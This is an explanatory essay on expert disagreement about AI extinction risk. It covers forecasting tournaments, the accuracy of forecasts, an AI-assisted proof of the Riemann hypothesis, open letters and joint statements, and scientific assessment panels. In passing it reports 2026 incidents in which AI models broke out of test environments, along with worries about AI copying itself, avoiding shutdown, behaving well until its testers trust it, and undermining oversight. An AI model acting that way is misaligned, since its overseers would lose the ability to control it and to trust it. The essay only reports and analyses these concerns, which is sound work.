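Opinions differ between professions in the way we would expect if self-interest influenced them. Field asked respondents how much they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 5, that catastrophic risks are overstated. Industry respondents averaged 3.57, academics 3.27 and safety researchers 1.57. Engineers may not want to believe that their product is dangerous, and safety researchers' funding depends on other people believing that AI is dangerous.

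But people also choose jobs that fit their beliefs, and the groups were small, with about 18 people from industry and 10 from safety. The expert panel is much larger, and its forecasts differed little between computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people from industry. That is some evidence that employment doesn't strongly affect people's views, though most of those forecasts were about progress rather than danger.

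Professional pride could push opinions in either direction. Klainerman suspects that academics are alarmed partly because AI now threatens their own work, after years of telling other people to adapt. A mathematician might also have an interest in believing that the most creative part of mathematics will remain human. Having such an interest doesn't make either of them wrong. Researchers could measure the effect of interests by checking whether people's estimates change after they move between universities, companies and safety groups.

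### The tournament of 2022

If disagreement came mainly from poor communication, a long and well-organized argument should reduce it. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this between June and October 2022 in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants were either superforecasters or experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how the tournament worked. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined online groups made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, where they could talk and revise their forecasts. After that, the organizers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts for another round of debate and revision. Most participants spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

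The institute offered prizes for accurate forecasts about 2024 and 2030. This wouldn't work for 2100, because most participants will be dead by then and nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction. So for distant dates it used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and the most accurate scored best. It also gave prizes for good written explanations, to encourage participants to share their best arguments.

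These were the median forecasts when the tournament ended, according to the Forecasting Research Institute:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction or leaves fewer than 5,000 people, by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| The same, by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| The same, by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

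Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that experts and superforecasters discussed their disagreement for four months without either side materially moving the other. The experts' estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 was still about eight times as high as the superforecasters'. Karger and colleagues think this lack of movement would be puzzling if people weighed evidence as ideal reasoners do, but makes more sense if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think.

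Definitions can't explain this gap, because everyone answered the same precisely worded questions. Different expectations about when AGI would arrive explain a little of it. After the tournament, the institute asked 78 superforecasters and about 20 AI experts to suppose that AGI had arrived by 2070, meaning cheap AI that could fully replace human labor or a change of similar size. The superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times, so most of the disagreement was about what would happen after AGI arrived.

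In the written arguments, some of that disagreement was about whether an AI could kill everyone. Skeptics thought this would be extremely hard even for an advanced AI, because millions of people live in remote places, an AI would gain little from the effort of hunting them down, and people would defend themselves. The other side replied that AI might use engineered diseases, nuclear weapons or technology that nobody has invented yet, and that it might need to succeed only once.

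Participants with the best reciprocal scores, which measure how well they predicted other participants' forecasts, gave lower estimates of extinction risk. This is only weak evidence that better forecasters were less worried. The superforecasters scored higher than the experts only because they were better at predicting the forecasts of other superforecasters, many of whom they may have known. Both groups were equally good at predicting the experts' forecasts.

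The two groups agreed more about where to direct resources. When the institute asked them to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among threats to humanity, both gave the largest share to AI. A person who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 0.38% can still think the risk deserves more attention than it gets.

### Eight weeks of argument about AI

The tournament covered many threats, so participants had limited time for AI. The institute therefore ran a second study on AI alone in April and May 2023. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

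The skeptical side had nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The concerned side had eleven domain experts, recruited through the wider effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study. For eight weeks the two sides read background material, wrote to each other and talked on video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

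Each side estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The definition was narrower than usual, covering human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with either fewer than a million people or a tiny world economy. A world where machines permanently ruled billions of people would not necessarily count.

| Group | Median before | Median after |
|---|---|---|
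| Skeptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

The small movement on the concerned side was partly due to events outside the discussion. Six of its members lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

Both groups could summarize each other's arguments well, so not knowing the other side's case doesn't explain the result either. This is the best evidence against the idea that skeptics would worry if they knew the arguments. But most of these skeptics were superforecasters, not AI researchers, and the institute had chosen people who disagreed strongly, so the evidence isn't conclusive.

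### How the study measured what divided them

The two sides looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change people's estimates. Most cruxes had to have an answer by 2030. Participants estimated how likely a "yes" was and what they would then think about catastrophe after a "yes" or a "no". For example, a person at 25% might give the crux a 20% chance of a yes, and expect to fall to 6.2% after a yes and rise to 29.7% after a no. Weighted by their probabilities, these two figures must add up to the present estimate:

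20% × 6.2% + 80% × 29.7% ≈ 25%

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues then gave each crux two scores. Value of information measures how much a person can expect to learn from the answer, and value of discrimination measures how far the answer should narrow the gap between the two sides.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Skeptics would become more worried if the answer was yes, and concerned people would become less worried if it was no. But the answer should narrow the gap for a typical pair by only about 5%, from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points.

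Simple arithmetic shows why it is hard to do better. Suppose a concerned person at 25% thinks a yes and a no are equally likely, and would move to 35% after a yes or 15% after a no. A skeptic at 1% gives a yes only a 10% chance, and would move to 5.5% or 0.5%. The gap between them is 24 points now. It would be 29.5 points after a yes and 14.5 after a no. If the true chance of a yes is 30%, halfway between their guesses, the average gap afterwards is:

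30% × 29.5 + 70% × 14.5 = 19 points

But if both had agreed on the true chance of a yes, the average gap would have stayed at 24 points, because each person's estimate after learning the answer would, on average, equal their estimate before. A crux narrows the gap on average only when the two sides disagree about how likely a yes is. The poor scores therefore suggest that the two sides didn't disagree enough about the next few years for events by 2030 to narrow the gap much.

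Concerned participants and skeptics disagreed about the longer term. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But the median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among concerned participants and 2450 among skeptics. Skeptics generally assumed that the world changes slowly. Concerned participants started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for others, as it was for large mammals on most continents once humans arrived. They also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps, while skeptics wanted to see the dangerous behavior first.

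The two groups nearly agreed when the institute asked about a wider range of bad outcomes over a thousand years. The concerned side gave a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives miserable, and the skeptics gave 30%. This suggests that "AI risk" partly means different things to the two sides. But the institute changed both the period and the range of outcomes, so we can't tell which change mattered more. Many skeptics also thought their own low estimates were alarming, and one wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

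The skeptics said real demonstrations of dangerous behavior would persuade them more than theory would. The incidents of summer 2026, in which AI models broke out of test environments, are closer to such a demonstration than anything available in 2023. They don't fully match the crux, since a model can break out of a test environment without copying itself or avoiding shutdown. Asking the same 22 people again would show whether the incidents changed their minds.

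### Who has been more accurate?

When argument doesn't settle a disagreement, a natural next step is to see whose predictions are more accurate. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the average probability each group had given to what happened.

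| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts were clearly more accurate on these four questions. But the two groups were almost equally accurate across all 38, which included questions on climate technology and nuclear weapons. The experts were too optimistic about green hydrogen, for example, expecting it to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50.

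Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Many of the questions favored such rules because they were about things that change slowly or unlikely events that didn't happen, so the result doesn't show that extending a trend is always wise. But it is a problem for anyone who dismisses extrapolation as unscientific while trusting their own judgment.

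Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk, so the results give little reason to trust either side's estimate of extinction risk over the other's.

Experts have continued to underestimate AI. In November and December 2025, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted that the best AI would score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that a model scored 33% soon after the survey closed. One reader pointed out that this was only 5 of the 15 problems, and that earlier models had together already solved 3. The model still reached 33% nearly five years earlier than the median expert had predicted.

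Some forecasters have learned from such surprises. In the summer of 2025 and again nine months later, the panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where 8 is a technology as important as electricity and 9 is one as important as agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, which reduced the gap between them from 0.36 to 0.17. Nobody had organized a debate in between, so events, or the news about them, seem to have narrowed the gap more than months of argument did in the tournament. But the ratings measure impact rather than danger, and three-quarters of participants stayed within one point of their first answer.

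### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), which ran from August 18 to September 15, asked 277 experts how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven mathematics problems, each with a $1 million prize, and only one had been solved. The median estimate was 60%, but a quarter of the experts said more than 81% and another quarter said less than 30%.

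It happened about 14 years before the deadline. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Anthropic's AI, Claude. The community behind Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, verified the proof. OpenAI had announced a solution to another of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, that September. Outside mathematicians disputed the credit for that result (Axios, *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, 2026), so the Riemann proof is the cleaner test.

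How wrong were the experts? A median of 60% correctly made the event more likely than not. But suppose the chance in each month had been constant. Then 60% by the end of 2040, about 183 months after the survey, implies a chance of a solution within the first 14 months of:

1 − 0.4^(14/183) ≈ 7%

A single event with a 7% chance isn't enough to discredit a forecast, but together with the Olympiad and the programming problems, it looks like part of a pattern. Forecasters outside the panel were surprised too. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that "Forecasters still had Riemann at 2035 one week earlier".

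The proof also bears on Klainerman's claim that conceptual work will remain human. Alpöge says he guided the project towards a promising setting, and that Claude then suggested a crucial and unexpected way to adapt an older argument. That suggestion sounds like the result of more than a fast search through known methods. But the mathematician James Maynard told the BBC that he doubts anyone fully understands the proof yet, according to the Israeli newspaper Globes. Until people do, it will be hard to tell whether it contains the kind of new concept Klainerman has in mind.

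### What success in mathematics shows about extinction

Yudkowsky considers the proof a warning. He expects its methods to work on anything people can test conclusively, including making AI better at building AI. If he is right, the proof makes an intelligence explosion more likely and brings it closer. The proof doesn't show that the resulting system would have harmful goals or that people would lose control of it.

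An estimate of extinction risk combines several judgments, and progress in mathematics mostly affects the first, whether very powerful AI will exist. A skeptic might give a 90% chance that it will exist this century, a 5% chance that it would then escape control, and a 5% chance that it would then kill everyone. A concerned person might agree on the 90% but give 50% for each of the other two.

Skeptic: 90% × 5% × 5% ≈ 0.2%

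Concerned: 90% × 50% × 50% ≈ 22%

These invented figures are close to what the two sides in the adversarial collaboration believed. If both now become certain that powerful AI is coming, the skeptic moves to 0.25% and the concerned person to 25%. Both have learned something important, but their estimates still differ by a factor of 100.

In practice, judgments about how fast AI will progress and how dangerous it will be aren't independent. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that when it asked its panel about catastrophe, forecasters on both sides wrote that faster progress raises the risk by leaving society less time to adapt. Fast progress should therefore make a skeptic somewhat more worried, as the superforecasters' rise from 0.225% to 1% suggests. People who predicted fast progress also deserve some extra trust about what AI will be able to do next, but much less about whether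 it will obey, because none of the mathematical or programming questions tested that.

The absence of a catastrophe won't do much to settle the disagreement for some time. In the tournament, the superforecasters put the chance of human extinction by 2030 at 0.0001%, and the AI experts put it at 0.02%. Both groups were almost certain that humanity would survive until then, so its survival will be only very weak evidence for one group's view over the other's. Tests of whether advanced systems deceive people or resist shutdown should be more informative, since the two sides expect somewhat different results.

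AI itself may soon offer forecasts of the risk. Scott Alexander writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the AIs of the time did significantly worse on questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?", though people in the field expect gradual improvement. Estimating the risk from a machine that nobody has built means answering a question of this kind. An AI's answer would also have the same weakness as a superforecaster's, because its track record would come from questions about other things.

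## What do open letters and joint statements show about expert agreement?

Thousands of researchers have signed the same warnings about AI, yet experts still disagreed widely about the risk of extinction after months of structured argument. People can sign the same carefully worded statement while disagreeing about how large the danger is or what to do about it.

### Three texts from 2023 and 2025

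In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter of about 600 words. Its signatories say AI laboratories are in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that nobody can reliably control. They ask every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for at least six months, and want governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories can't pause quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared rules that make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also lists longer-term measures, such as new regulators and liability for harm.

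Signatories of the May 2023 extinction statement agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Anyone who signs it accepts that the risk is above zero and worth serious effort. The statement is a single sentence of 22 words, and it contains no probability, date, account of how extinction would happen, or specific request to companies or governments.

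The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, is almost as short, at 30 words, but calls for much more, namely a prohibition. Its claims about danger are all in a preamble, which lists concerns ranging from economic obsolescence to extinction.

| | Pause letter | Extinction statement | Call for a prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Stop training systems beyond GPT-4 | Treat extinction risk as a priority | Forbid the development of superintelligence |
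| Until when | At least six months | No time limit | Broad scientific consensus on safety, and strong public buy-in |
| Organizer | Future of Life Institute | Center for AI Safety | Future of Life Institute |
| Prominent signatories | Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Elon Musk | Bengio, Russell, Geoffrey Hinton, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis, Dario Amodei | Bengio, Russell, Hinton, Steve Bannon, Susan Rice |
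| Conspicuously absent | Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Meta's leaders | Heads of the leading AI companies |
| Signatures | 27,565 by May 5, 2023 | Hundreds in the first week | 71,390 at one count |

Most signatories had no say in the wording and could only choose whether to sign. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) explains that the institute's staff wrote the pause letter in consultation with Bengio, Russell and the heads of several non-profits, and that everyone else learned of it when the institute asked them to sign.

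The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the extinction statement, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). They didn't sign the other two, but that doesn't show that they think superintelligence would be safe. The extinction statement committed them to nothing, while a pause or a ban would have stopped their most important work. They may also have doubted that their rivals would comply with either.

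The pause letter drew enormous attention but did not lead to a pause. In June 2026 the Future of Life Institute itself wrote that the letter "was not heeded", and the technology site The Decoder judges that it had no impact on the industry's pace. The extinction statement mainly gave later campaigners something to cite. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists the statement's signatories as evidence that leading researchers take the danger seriously. Senator Sanders and Representative Casar proposed a prohibition less than a year after the 2025 statement called for one, but so much else had happened by then that it is unclear how much the statement contributed.

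### The joint statements of 2026

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, which had 1,171 signatures at an early count. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they don't ask any company to slow down now. Google's head of AI safety and Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, both signed. Zhao's signature is a change, since Meta's leaders did not sign the extinction statement three years earlier.

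Two months later, more than 20 researchers published a paper on the intelligence explosion, which Stan (2026) describes in *The window for action may close*. Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark were among the authors, all writing in a personal capacity. They warned that AI systems that automate AI research could compress years of progress into months or less, and that losing control of them could, at the extreme, lead to human extinction. To show how far automation had already gone, they cited Anthropic's figures, in which the share of research and development work that AI did with only light human supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026.

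A joint paper shows much more about what people think than a list of signatures does, because co-authors endorse the reasons as well as the conclusion and can usually argue over the draft. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), which appeared in Science the following year, is one example. But it has only a couple of dozen co-authors, and they chose one another.

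In October, 420 scientists signed *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* after AI models had broken out of test environments. They recommend keeping models capable of cyberattacks off the internet by default, setting up an international body to standardize containment, and reporting every failure to that body. David Lie, a professor at the University of Toronto, told BetaKit that the drafters had first talked with people in the AI and security communities (*Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, 2026).

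Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the letter. *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reports his view that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, not an existential risk. But the letter never mentions extinction or superintelligence, and it acknowledges that the incidents can be seen as lapses in ordinary security practice, so LeCun could hold that view and still support every recommendation. A missing signature doesn't show whether the person was asked to sign or which part of the text they rejected.

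### How a list of names can change what people say

According to the preamble to the extinction statement, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), "it can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks from AI, and the statement is meant to overcome this.

Suppose 100 people work at a laboratory and 30 of them privately fear that AI will cause a catastrophe. Each will say so in public only if at least 20 colleagues do the same, so nobody speaks, and each of the 30 may think they are almost alone. If an organizer collects their signatures in confidence and publishes them all at once, each signatory appears alongside 29 colleagues and nobody has to go first. The other 70 also learn that this fear is not unusual at the laboratory, which makes it easier for any of them to express doubts later.

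Publishing the list also creates common knowledge, meaning everyone knows that everyone else has seen it. The organizers of the 2025 statement said this was their aim, and John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave it as a reason for signing *Pacing the Frontier*.

Open letters depend on secrecy before publication and genuine signatures afterwards. Someone shared the pause letter on social media early, and pranksters added the names of people who had never signed it. The institute then tightened its checks, and two months later the Center for AI Safety confirmed the signatories of its own statement by email or personal contact.

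These lists have plausibly made researchers more willing to speak, but the evidence is weak. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed *Pacing the Frontier* within about a day, and when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning six weeks later, colleagues openly agreed with him. But the summer's break-outs could explain this just as well. To distinguish between these explanations, someone would have to ask researchers, before and after a statement, how safe they felt voicing their opinion.

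The same process can also add names without adding independent judgment, as when a researcher signs mainly because Hinton did. Many people sign more than one statement, so a series of statements can look like a growing consensus when it partly repeats the same names.

### Fewer commitments, more names

People who draft a statement have to choose between saying more and getting more signatures, because every added claim gives someone a reason to refuse. Longer texts usually contain more claims, but the claims matter more than the length. None of the three chief executives who had signed the extinction statement signed the later call for a prohibition, though it is only eight words longer.

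In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz examines the wording of the July 2026 statement. The drafters asked for preparation rather than a slowdown, used the new word "pacing" instead of "pause", and didn't spell out the threat to human survival. This let people sign whether or not they thought the time to slow down had come. Mowshowitz thinks the drafters included about as much content as they could without losing signatures.

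People with very different estimates of the risk can sign the same statement, so we learn less from each signature. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* lists among the signatories of the extinction statement a researcher who puts the probability of doom above 80%. Someone who puts it at 1% could also sign, because a 1% chance of extinction would still justify making it a global priority.

The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* shows through signatories' comments that the July 2026 signatories disagree too. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI doesn't know what form the tools should take and hopes they won't become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because Sawyer considers a plan better than a panicked response to a crisis. These comments are more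 informative than the list of names, but only 76 of the 1,171 signatories had left one.

Vague wording is also easy to misread. ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN story, reported that staff had urged the government to slow AI development, though Sawyer, for one, had not.

### Why signatures can't measure agreement

Suppose 1,000 people sign a statement in a field of 10,000. The list would look the same in either of these cases:

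| | Field A | Field B |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Agreed but didn't sign | 200 | 0 |
| Undecided | 100 | 3,000 |
| Opposed | 200 | 6,000 |
| Never asked | 8,500 | 0 |

In a hypothetical Field A, organizers asked 1,500 people and 1,200 agreed, or 80%. If the people they didn't ask have similar views, about 80% of the field agrees. In a hypothetical Field B, organizers asked everyone and 10% agreed. Newspapers could print the headline "1,000 scientists warn" in both cases.

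The real figures are just as hard to interpret. Mowshowitz quotes a count by Andrew Trask, made on the evening *Pacing the Frontier* appeared, that compares its signatures with the number of employees on LinkedIn:

| Company | Share who signed | Signatures | Employees, to the nearest hundred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,200 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,500 |
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,600 |

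The signatures don't show how many experts at these companies agree with the statement. Tyler Johnston, who founded an AI watchdog group, told Fortune that it showed "such strong consensus", but 96% of the companies' employees hadn't signed. That figure doesn't show that experts disagreed, because the headcounts presumably include lawyers and salespeople, the organizers seem to have concentrated on senior staff, and many people may not have heard of the statement before that evening. The share of staff who signed is five times as high at Anthropic as at Google DeepMind. Anthropic's staff may be more worried, but the organizers may also have known more people there, or staff may have felt safer signing something their chief executive had signed.

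The signature totals for the Future of Life Institute's pause letter and 2025 statement are even weaker evidence of expert opinion, because anyone could sign. The institute's list of prominent signatories to the pause letter includes a children's book author and a professor of molecular evolution, and 5,000 of the 71,390 signatures on the 2025 statement came from a petition by another campaign group, Ekō.

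Signatures can still establish a minimum number of people who hold a view. More than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies were willing to say publicly that AI might advance beyond our ability to control it. Anonymous surveys had already found many worried researchers, but signatures are stronger evidence because signatories risk their reputations. To learn about the rest of the field, we would need to know how many people the organizers asked and how many refused. Organizers could easily publish those numbers but have little reason to advertise refusals.

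### Objections and replies

The pause letter attracted the most criticism, and the institute answered much of it within days. Some critics said the letter fed the hype about AI. The institute replied that systems were already competitive with humans at many tasks, and that it might be wrong about AGI, but the implications would be profound if it was right. Others asked what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. The institute suggested a limit on the computation used in training, which most researchers considered a good proxy for power. That was reasonable in 2023, though such a limit would miss improvements from better methods.

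When critics objected that other countries would catch up, the institute replied that six months was too short for that. Supporters of the 2025 prohibition can't use this reply, because their ban has no end date. They have to argue that other countries would join, or that nobody would gain from building superintelligence first.

Other critics thought the letter focused on the wrong dangers. Its first footnote cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence* alongside *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about the harms of existing language models. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others who wrote that paper published a rival statement, arguing that regulators should deal with what companies are doing now rather than with imagined future minds. The institute replied that present harms also concerned it and that the two causes were not mutually exclusive. Counting citations as support can therefore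 be misleading.

Some people who fear superintelligence also disliked the letter. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Mowshowitz recalls refusing to sign because it was deeply flawed, and he now regrets having welcomed it. Opponents have used it for years to mock anyone who warns about advanced AI, as if all of them had wanted that pause. Mowshowitz shares the organizers' central fear, so his refusal is another reason not to count missing names as opposition.

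*Pacing the Frontier* had critics on several sides. The AI writer Nathan Lambert, in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, objects that nobody can measure the frontier, but still prefers "pacing" to "pause". This is a serious practical problem, though the statement partly acknowledges it by saying that the necessary tools don't exist yet. Industry supporters of openly available models had their own letter that July. Scott (2026) argues in *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* that the two letters only seem contradictory, since both leave large companies in charge.

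### Who would decide that scientists agree?

Unlike the earlier texts, the 2025 statement makes a "broad scientific consensus" on safety one of its two conditions for lifting the ban. It doesn't specify who would judge whether that consensus exists, which scientists count, how many must agree, or what would count as safe enough.

Even the statement's prominent supporters describe the test differently. In the Future of Life Institute's launch announcement, Bengio says we must work out how to design systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people", whether by accident or through misuse. Hardly any technology could pass that test. Russell says the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. That sounds more like the rules for licensing a nuclear power station. Another signatory told readers of Asia Times that it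 was a global ban. All three could sign because the text doesn't specify which of these it means.

Whether the ban is lifted could depend on which scientists are chosen. Researchers at AI companies know the most about the newest systems but would profit from lifting the ban. Academics are more independent but may never have worked with these systems. AI safety specialists would probably be the hardest to convince.

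A threshold would be just as contentious. Suppose governments lifted the ban once two-thirds of AI researchers put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment below 10%. That is a very lax standard, since no regulator would approve an aircraft with a 9% chance of crashing. The field would still have failed it in 2023, when only 53% of those who answered AI Impacts' general question put the chance below 10%. The comparison is imperfect because those researchers were judging AI in general, and they might answer differently about a particular design after seeing the evidence for its safety.

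It is also unclear how researchers could produce that evidence during the ban. They could test weaker systems and work on theory, but if a capable system can behave well until its testers trust it, good results from weaker systems wouldn't settle whether a superintelligence was safe. People who accept this argument might never join the consensus, and by their standard the ban would be permanent in practice, while others might think the condition met after a few years of good test results.

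Governments would also need to know what a ban covered. The preamble describes superintelligence as able to outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the launch announcement uses "most". A system that beat everyone at mathematics, programming and science but was poor at managing people might therefore be banned under the announcement's definition but not the preamble's.

In 2023 the institute wrote that it didn't think full consensus on all the difficult issues was possible. That is compatible with calling for broad consensus, which is easier to reach, but whether the condition is met then depends on how many dissenters "broad" allows. If a company claimed to have met the condition, both sides would have an interest in the answer. Governments would therefore do better to choose the judges and the threshold before anyone knows whom the choice would favor.

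## Can an official scientific panel establish what experts agree on?

Governments that wanted to know whether scientists agreed about superintelligence would probably ask an official panel. The usual model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has published assessments of climate science since 1990. AI has two rough equivalents. One is the group of experts who write the International AI Safety Report. The other is a United Nations panel that, according to an AFP story in SpaceDaily, aims to be for AI what the IPCC is for global warming. Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the UN panel.

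### How the climate panel reaches agreement

The IPCC does no research of its own. Its unpaid authors read what other scientists have published and judge what it shows. Hicks and Ward explain that governments, observer organizations and the scientists who run each working group draw up lists of candidates. Those scientists then choose authors from the lists and from other experts they know through their work.

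Under the IPCC (2018) procedures, other experts comment on a first draft, then governments and experts comment on a second. Lead authors then decide the final text of the chapters. If scientists still differ significantly, IPCC (2024) rules require the review editors, who did not write the chapter, to make sure an annex describes the differences.

Authors express uncertainty in a fixed vocabulary. They rate their confidence in a finding from very low to very high, depending on how good the evidence is and how far it agrees. When they can estimate a probability, they use words with set meanings:

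| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Successive IPCC reports let readers see how the science has changed. In 2001 the panel said greenhouse gases had likely caused most of the recent warming. In 2007 it called this very likely, and in 2013 it said it was extremely likely, meaning a probability of at least 95%, that human influence was the dominant cause.

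Governments take part again at the end. They accept the long chapters as a whole, which the IPCC (2018) defines as finding them "comprehensive, objective and balanced" without discussing each line. But they must all agree on the short summary for policymakers, line by line. In 2023, delegates from 195 nations spent a week on one such summary, according to EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text of the Latest IPCC*.

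The main benefit of sentence-by-sentence approval is that a government can't easily dismiss a text it has approved. The main drawback is that governments can weaken the text. EcoWatch, citing the only media outlet allowed in the room, reports that large emitters and fossil fuel producers, including the United States, China and Saudi Arabia, weakened the 2023 summary. The authors can refuse changes that contradict their chapters, so governments have more influence over what the summary emphasizes or leaves out than over the facts in it.

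The process is also slow and doesn't catch every mistake. A full assessment takes roughly six years, and the 2007 one included a false claim that Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035. After the press reported errors in that assessment, the IPCC asked for an outside review and changed several procedures, including how authors evaluate uncertainty.

### The International AI Safety Report

World leaders asked for the International AI Safety Report at an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, England, in 2023. The British government commissioned it, and staff at the UK AI Security Institute provide the secretariat, according to *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (PR Newswire, 2026). The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), has contributions from 96 experts. The second is *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare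 and colleagues, 2026).

A team of more than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition. Outside specialists commented on early drafts. Nominees of about 30 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the UN then commented on a full draft, as did a group of senior researchers and reviewers from companies and civil society. The writers had to consider these comments but incorporated them only "where appropriate", so nobody outside the writing team could block a sentence.

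Governments don't approve the report's text, which saves time but means they haven't committed themselves to it. Both editions carry a disclaimer that the report doesn't necessarily represent the views of Bengio, any individual writer or adviser, or the governments that supported it. The writers describe disagreements in the main text, usually in the form "some experts think this and others think that", rather than in an annex for dissent like the IPCC's.

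Both editions cover loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control. This is the part closest to superintelligence, and the wording changed between them:

| | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of regaining control | "No clear path" to it | "Extremely costly or impossible" |
| Systems of the time | "Broad consensus" that they lack the necessary capabilities | They lack the capabilities but show "early signs" of them |
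| How likely experts think it is | "Some consider it implausible, some consider it likely to occur", and some see a "modest-likelihood risk" that deserves attention | Some consider it implausible, and others "sufficiently likely" to merit attention |
| Period | The next several years | None given |
| What the risk depends on | What AI will be able to do, and whether it would use those abilities against us | The same, and where people deploy it |
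| Progress since the last edition | "Modest advancement" in relevant capabilities | More advanced planning and undermining of oversight; models regularly recognize tests |

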